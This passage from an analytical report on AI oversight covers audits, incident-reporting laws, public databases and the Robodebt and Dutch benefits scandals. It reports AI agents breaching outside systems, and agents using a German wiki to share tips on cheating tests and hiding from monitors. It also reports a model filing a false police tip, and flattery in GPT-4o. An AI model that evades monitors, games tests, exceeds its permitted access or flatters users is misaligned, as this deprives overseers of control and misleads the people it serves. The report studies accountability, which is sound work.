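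The law required an auditor independent of the employer but let the employer decide what would be audited. Before enforcement began, Raji and colleagues had warned that many such rules specify in detail what an audit should contain but assume that the company will commission and control the audit. A simple requirement that every large employer declare whether it uses such software would have made the students' task easier. The city could then have checked a random sample of those that answered "no."

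### Giving auditors more access

Newer proposals deal mostly with the developers of advanced models. According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face intrusion that an independent investigator would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, the developer would also train versions of the model without certain data to see which data caused the behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR on four incidents of its own grants some of this. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it.

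These terms would have fixed the main weakness of the OpenAI review, its narrow date range, but they still depend on the developer's consent. California has begun to change this with SB 53, a law under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step, but say the state needs stronger independent assessment and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

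Neither METR's list nor SB 53 gives an auditor the evidence needed to find the refund error. That evidence was in the order records of 4,000 shops, and the developer's transcripts would have shown only a polite refusal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI companies often treat documentation as optional and keep poor logs, and that audits after deployment can delay repairs while harm spreads. An auditor could have read the necessary 150 refund requests in about 12 hours, but would have needed the delivery date for each one. Getting the shops' permission to see their records could have taken months, unless the developer had made access a condition of using the model.

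## Do incident reports reach those who can act?

The shops have the delivery dates that an auditor would struggle to get, and their staff hear from the customers the model turns away. An incident report could take that knowledge to the developer without an audit, but six steps have to succeed. Someone must notice the error, judge it worth reporting and file a report. An office must then sort it from the others, someone must investigate, and the lesson must reach people who run similar systems.

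Losses compound from stage to stage. If 70% of cases survive each of the six stages, 12% survive all of them, and making one stage perfect raises this only to 17%. If one stage is much worse than the rest, improving that stage helps most. For example, if 6% of cases survive the filing stage and 70% survive each of the others, 1% get through, and doubling the filing rate helps more than perfecting any other stage.

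### Noticing and telling the right person

People often can't see the error that harms them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let testers extract a user's sensitive information by planting instructions in an email. The user saw nothing to report. Hugging Face did notice the July intrusion, but OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face announced it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026).

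An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the company told the Australian government 84 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI had known for a month by then and sent its message to a general public inbox. OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach. It later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

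### What the law requires companies to report

A company that notices an error has to decide whether the law requires a report. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 sets them for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 but kept the duties on general-purpose models in force, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

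| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
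| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Federal practices of 16 October | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, or a near miss | None fixed | Affected parties, then two federal AI centres | Voluntary |

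Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the dates for Article 73 in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour limit as New York's, according to Fischer and Presta.

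The legal definitions of a reportable incident are narrower than the terms suggest. In the EU, a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

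The refund error cost 64,000 customers about $2.6 million and would not clearly trigger any of these rules. A faulty hospital tool might trigger Article 73, but if it counts as a regulated medical device, its maker has no duty to report until August 2028. Even then, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already on the market fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. A hospital could use an old version for years without its maker ever having to file a report.

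The routes for outsiders are also narrow. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three that the AI Office has set up. Anyone can complain about an AI system under the Office's authority, but they must give their name and can't use this route to complain about a developer's duties for general-purpose models. Staff and contractors can report anonymously. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain if they suspect its developer has broken the rules. None of these routes is a natural place for a shop supervisor to report a wrong refusal, which looks like a mistake rather than a violation.

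### The Hugging Face case under each set of rules

The Hugging Face intrusion alarmed governments but injured no one, so it shows where each reporting threshold lies. California officials said it fell below theirs, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It would probably have fallen below New York's too. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition the states share.

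Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report of the incident. Soon after the intrusion, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law did not. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that it did, but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argues that the Act can still apply when a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, according to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx.

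OpenAI reported anyway. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that Commission officials told reporters both companies had informed them before going public. OpenAI went public the day after it connected the intrusion to its own agents, so it told the officials well within five days. The Commission later found the companies' information insufficient and asked for more. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations.

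The federal practices would have given a clear answer much earlier. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definition, and Hoefer notes that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the developer. What OpenAI staff saw agents doing in late May, 46 days before the intrusion, arguably met the definition. But the practices did not exist until October, and they only invite companies to share such events with the government.

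Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and nine more to notify the police, so a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved only six of the 81 days.

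### Why people don't file

OpenAI formally reported one incident but not another, though it was similarly unclear whether the law required either report. It filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, even though the event doesn't obviously meet the legal definition (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

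When reporting depends on individual judgement, many incidents go unreported. Drug regulators, for example, rely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The rate was nearly as high for serious reactions in hospitals. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found that health workers often put off reporting or believed that only severe reactions needed it.

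Aviation does much better with some events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A bird leaves a mark on the aircraft, and several people who can each report it separately may see it. AI errors such as wrong refusals are closer to the medical case, because a wrong refusal can look like shop policy, just as a side effect can look like the illness that the drug was treating.

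Aviation regulators also protect people who admit mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Pilots can be candid with NASA because it has no power to punish them. Its analysts remove names before sharing what they learn, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

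AI companies would be harder to protect in the same way. Removing a pilot's name from a report leaves many thousands of pilots who could have written it, but only a handful of developers could have reported an unreleased model that found thousands of software flaws. A company also has more to lose than a pilot. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which is useful for preventing future incidents but also as evidence in a lawsuit over the one reported.

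Suppose filing a report exposes a company to $3 million in expected legal costs, while hiding the incident would cost $20 million if someone found out. Filing is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 15%. Either halving the cost of reporting or doubling the penalty for concealment lowers that threshold to 7.5%. Better ways to trace agents to their developers raise the chance of discovery.

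The Code of Practice makes filing a report slightly less risky by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". But Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because people who expect a fine stay quiet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists both early detection and accountability as aims of Article 73. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems instead, one for confidential learning and another that lets citizens trigger a regulator's audit. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) likewise favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

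### Sorting, investigating and sharing

More reports create a new problem for the office that has to read them. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users filed a report each week, it would receive 120,000 a week, more than NASA's system gets in a year. At five minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, a full week's work for 250 people.

Software could do the first sorting. Suppose that 120 of the week's reports describe serious harm, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Staff would then read about 2,500 reports, which five people could manage, and would miss six serious ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an early test that compared eight language models' classifications of incidents with those of two experts. The test used only ten incidents, too few to show how often a model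 would discard an unusual but serious case. A filter that runs on the same model as the product may also make the same mistakes.

NASA's analysts sort reports by urgency and send an alert when one describes a hazard that needs quick action. Singer and colleagues say it is still an open question how California should do this. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the duty to report passes to the deployer if it can't reach the developer, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. Such a rule would have helped in the refund case, where the supervisor's message sat at the developer's support desk for a week, though the shop still couldn't have repaired the model.

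Investigators then have to reconstruct what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a US government workshop with more than 400 participants that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If a failure recurs in one replay out of 50, an investigator who runs 20 replays has a 33% chance of seeing it. Under the federal practices, developers should therefore preserve the model, its logs and any actions that its safeguards rejected, and have models from another family check the findings. Cross-checking matters because some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, as Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.

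Sharing lessons from one developer's incident can help others find their own. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted a search in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own, but nobody required OpenAI to publish what it learned. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share certain threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

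### What the public databases capture

Public databases should let people learn from incidents that companies do not report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident Report 2026 May June July* (2026) lists 148 new entries in three months. These range from fraud to disputes over rent-setting software, and give regulators and journalists examples they might otherwise forget. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI-related headlines from around the world.

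*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that both mostly record news events, which may involve any AI system. One entry concerned police in New Orleans who used banned face-recognition software. That is worth recording, but it doesn't show how often the software misidentifies people. If the number of entries doubled, the cause could be more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering AI.

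The databases therefore miss common but dull errors such as the wrong refusals, and they can be late to add the incidents they do capture. The first of the 148 entries concerns advice from an AI agent inside Meta on 18 March, which the database added at least six weeks later. Wei and Heim add that the databases lack industry support and often lack the technical detail needed to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

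There is also no complete list of the events that companies disclose. The co-founder of a security company, writing in TechRadar, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, but thinks the true number is above 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party.

### How weak reports add up

Dai and colleagues propose collecting individuals' reports about one system and looking for patterns in them. Any single report may be mistaken, so the method tests whether the reports as a whole depart from what is normal.

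Suppose each of the 4,000 shops in the refund case usually gets one complaint about a refund every ten days, or 400 a day in total. The faulty update causes 4,000 wrong refusals a day. If only 6% of those customers complain, as with drug side effects, there are 240 extra complaints a day. Each shop would go from one complaint every ten days to about one every six, which its staff would hardly notice. The combined total would rise from 400 to 640 a day, far more than the usual random variation of about 20. Even if only one shop in ten shared its complaints, the total would rise from 40 to 64, an increase nearly four times the usual variation.

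The weakness of this method is that complaints also rise when people become more willing to complain. A news story about refunds could double them without any new fault. Drug regulators reduce this problem by comparing shares instead of totals, using the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of reports on this product that mention the problem / share of reports on other products that mention it.

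If 5% of refund complaints normally concern late parcels, the faulty update raises that share to 260 out of 640, or 41%. Shops that use other models still see 5%, so the ratio between the two shares is about 8. A news story that doubles every kind of complaint leaves the ratio at 1. A fault that all the rival models share also leaves it at 1, because the comparison group has the same problem, so the ratio can't detect an error that the whole industry makes.

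US health agencies similarly compare reports of each side effect in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System with its usual frequency. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, but only later analysis of the reports showed that the raised risk was in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have identified this group sooner.

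Complaints systems that handle each case separately can miss patterns across cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action resulting from patterns in these complaints, though academics have found troubling patterns in them. A similar system for refunds might get each customer $40 but leave the faulty model in place.

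Whether incident reports lead to a fix depends partly on who collects them. A developer knows when it released each update and can reverse it, but it can also ignore a pattern in the reports. An outside group can publicise the problem but can't see the developer's records. A hospital or a large shop that uses the system has less power to fix the problem than the developer but more influence than an outside group, because it can threaten to end its contract.

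### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes, which between them address most of the stages at which reports get lost.

| GovAI's recommendation | Stage it helps | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Judging | Far more reports, and an unclear boundary |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Judging | Developers must reveal unreleased work |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Investigating | Few qualified investigators |
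| Make it easier to trace agents to those responsible | Noticing | Criminals can remove identifiers |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigating | Customers' privacy |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Filing | It could shelter careless companies |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Sharing | Published details can help attackers |

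One reason to report near misses is that regulators would learn of escapes sooner. Suppose that one escape in 50 does serious harm. If companies report only the harmful ones, there is a 67% chance that regulators will receive no reports from the first 20 escapes. Hennis points out that the Code of Practice already calls for developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks. However, it does not require them to report every near miss to the AI Office.

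The federal definition of a near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A developer might apply that to an agent that tried to open a forbidden website once and was blocked, but an agent that tried every hour would then generate 24 reports a day. A workable rule could require monthly totals for blocked attempts and a full report only when an agent got past at least one safeguard. Regulators could then see a rising trend without reading thousands of descriptions, though companies would need to count attempts in the same way. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards for AI incidents exist yet, and the US government is still planning guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

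Protection for early reporters could follow the aviation model and exclude reckless conduct and incidents that injure people. It should also expire, because a company that reports a fault within days deserves some leniency, but not if the same fault causes a second incident six months later.

Even all seven changes would leave a gap for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. New York's law places its duties on the companies that build the most expensive models. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, so that companies that deploy a model or supply the software around it also report what they see.

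### Incidents with several causes

Sometimes no company considers an incident its own. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident. When pricing programs at German fuel stations began reacting to one another, prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each program did what its owner wanted, so an investigator who examined them one at a time might find no fault.

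Harm can also come from many small steps. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had Claude carry them out without telling it their purpose. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft guidance, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues.

Requiring companies to report only the harm their own systems caused works badly when several companies' systems are involved. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent moves an operation forward, and a supplier's agent, which plans deliveries a day ahead, sends the blood too late. Each company can honestly conclude that its own system worked as intended and blame the other's, so neither files a report. If every company whose system took part had to report, the regulator would receive two reports and could put them together.

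Duplicate reports are useful in aviation. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's wildlife database and added information to another 7% that other people had also reported. Reports about AI agents would need a shared reference, such as an identifier that each agent passes on with its request. Without one, the regulator would have to guess from times and places which reports belong together, which would be much harder if companies used different clocks or recorded only their own agent's half of the exchange.

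## Do public scrutiny and elections force corrections?

People who get no answer from a company or a regulator can complain in public. Journalists and campaigners may take up the complaint, and voters may later remove the officials who ignored it. Since 2025, users' complaints have helped push AI companies to correct faults within days or weeks, but two governments that harmed people through automated systems resisted correction for years.

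### Faults that users noticed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter its users and, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive decisions.

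OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and only their impressions to weigh against the good results, so it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

User ratings also helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward for answers like those that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial had the same weakness. Suppose the old version gets a thumbs-up in 80% of rated conversations and the new one in 83%, but in one conversation in 200 the new version encourages someone to stop taking their medicine, and that person is pleased to hear it. The trial would count the harmful answer as a success, and a larger trial would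 only have made OpenAI more confident in the new version.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, these reports and OpenAI's own data had convinced the company to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Detection therefore took about three days and correction about two. Public complaints probably exposed the problem when ratings had not because people recognise flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

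Anthropic's users waited longer for a correction in the summer of 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three faults in the software that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | What users saw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers, with no obvious sign of a fault | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
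| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| An error in choosing the next word | 25–26 August | Worse answers, at irregular times | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Users first complained in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month because it couldn't distinguish the early reports from normal complaints. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones. The fault would then raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.03%, a smaller change than ordinary variation might cause. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, which would raise the rate to 1.64%.

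Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless the user had sent them in as feedback. Complaints were therefore some of the best evidence the company had. But when they jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change, which had made the first fault much worse.

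### Errors that no single user can see

People easily notice a Thai word in an English answer, but unequal treatment is much harder to see because they know only their own result. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 10% of applicants from one group and 15% of equally qualified applicants from another. Of every 100 applicants in the second group, the system refuses 15, five of whom would have got a loan if they had been in the first group. None of the 15 can tell whether they are among the five, and applicants in the first group have no reason to complain about the difference.

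Someone who holds the lender's records can compare the two refusal rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions from each group. That is about 680 here, and halving the gap nearly quadruples it.

Outsiders who lack an organization's records can sometimes test its decisions themselves. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, to which they had randomly assigned names. Employers called back about 10% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. No real applicant could have learned this from a rejection letter. The same method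 works on any AI system that accepts questions from the public, but hardly at all on a welfare office that deals only with real claimants.

### The German wiki

Some errors that affect no user still leave public traces. In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they used it for about two months as a message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others.

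The moderators could delete pages but could not stop the agents. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the episode. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the edits stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to the company. The collective inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down, which would mean the company knew about them by about mid-July.

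The public learned of the wiki incident from Reuters in early September. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 5 September it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites in this way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question and thought this case similar to ones it had already published. That is believable for a research laboratory, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left direct questions unanswered. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked whether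 the company knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, it refused to say.

The press forced OpenAI to make a disclosure and promise new rules on what it would disclose in future. Press coverage did not stop the agents, because they had already left the site. Reporters could establish what had happened because the agents wrote readable text on a public page, often under their developer's name. No outsider found the false police tip that an Anthropic model filed in July, which was not public.

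### Two benefit systems that took years to correct

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software used no machine learning, but it applied one faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people, much as a widely shared AI model would. It compared people's reported income with tax records and relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and claim benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and the department demands repayment.

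Australia's government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015. Critics were attacking it loudly by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator of the official inquiry. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims, a figure that probably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

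Unlike the rejected loan applicants, these people could often see the error. Many could not prove it, because the demands went back as far as 2010 and they no longer had their payslips. Those who appealed sometimes won. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, but it applied them only to the claimants in those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else.

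A Federal Court case finally ended the practice in 2019, and a group lawsuit led to an A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, was dismayed by evidence of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found that the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

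The Dutch affair lasted longer. The tax authority pays parents an allowance for childcare and reclaims it from those who were not entitled to it. The Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), dates the central error to 2009, when the authority decided that parents who had not paid their full share of the costs must return the entire allowance. It later applied the same penalty to administrative slips such as a missing signature. The state's own lawyer had advised that the authority could demand a proportionate amount instead.

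In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, Dutch ministers ordered tougher checks. A self-learning model with several dozen indicators selected applications for officials to examine by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection agency judged its use discriminatory. Parents could see a demand for repayment but not why the model had selected their file. The model learned from earlier applications labelled correct or incorrect, so if officials had marked innocent parents' files as incorrect, it may have learned to select more parents like them.

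Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare organisation. They assumed, without any data, that 80% of such parents were in the wrong. Even under that assumption, about 57 of the 287 parents in one case, known as CAF 11, were innocent, and investigators found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found 94% of these labels unjustified by current standards.

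Civil servants warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty, and parents were writing to the responsible minister by that December. In March 2017 an adviser inside the tax authority recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but managers decided against it. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the case. Ministers treated the case as isolated, and Parliament repeatedly received incomplete or wrong information.

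DutchNews.nl (2024) credits the broadcaster RTL with exposing the affair in 2018. In 2019, questions from RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* led officials to re-examine the CAF 11 evidence, and in June they accepted that it was too weak. Until then, the courts had made matters worse. The tax authority had sought a ruling from the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to confirm its strict rule, and then treated the ruling as proof that it had no choice. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the government ended the rule that December.

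The number of victims is still in dispute. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the state had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims by the end of 2025, with an average award of about €40,400. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents may not have been victims. Ministers were so afraid of treating parents unfairly again that they kept officials from using records of letters parents had received. The ministry replied that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file.

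| Case | First complaints | Fault ended | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattery | Late April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | Days |
| Claude's quality | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About six weeks |
| German wiki | June 2026 | About mid-July 2026 | About a month |
| Robodebt | By late 2016 | November 2019 | Three years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | December 2019 | Six years |

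Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied people can put pressure on an organisation by leaving or by complaining. ChatGPT's users could do both, and each complaint carried the threat that the customer would go elsewhere. Parents can't get childcare allowance from a different tax office. The Australian and Dutch governments also stood to lose money by admitting their errors. Robodebt was created to save money, and the Dutch benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks, which it had to recoup by cutting incorrect awards. Customers of the refund shops are in between, because they can leave the shop but have probably never heard of the developer whose model refused them.

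### Elections as a way to remove a government

Elections are meant to give people who cannot switch to another supplier some power over those in charge. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for elections as a means of correcting errors. He thought it better to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage than to ask who should rule, as political thinkers had done since Plato. He defined democracy as a system in which people can remove a government without bloodshed. On this view, voters don't have to choose wisely as long as they can dismiss a government.

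Popper also wanted reformers to make changes in small steps, so that they could notice their mistakes and undo them. Supporters of gradual AI deployment make a similar argument. But Popper's test concerns who governs, and removing a government corrects an error only if the next government knows about the error and wants to fix it.

The two benefit scandals show that elections and corrections can be only loosely connected. In May 2019, more than two years after criticism of Robodebt had become intense, Australians re-elected the government that was running it. The scheme stopped six months later because of a court case. The opposition won the next election, in 2022, after promising an official inquiry. The resulting report, the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explained the error and made 57 recommendations, but it came out in July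 2023, more than three and a half years after the error had ended.

The parliamentary report brought down the Dutch cabinet (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, 2024). Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who had chaired the ministers' anti-fraud committee, resigned with the cabinet in January 2021. He came first in the election two months later and formed the next government. The pandemic dominated that campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the affair. The 2023 election had a clearer effect. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the members of parliament who had pursued the scandal, founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats and entered government. Sandra Palmen, the adviser whose 2017 recommendation the managers had rejected, became the state secretary in charge of compensation in December 2024.

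### What voters reward

Even voters who know about a danger may give politicians little credit for preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results, county by county, with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but not where it had paid for preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A politician trying to win votes will therefore spend too much on relief and too little on preparation.

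A minister gets less public credit for funding an audit that finds a fault in an AI system before it harms anyone than for compensating the victims of a scandal.

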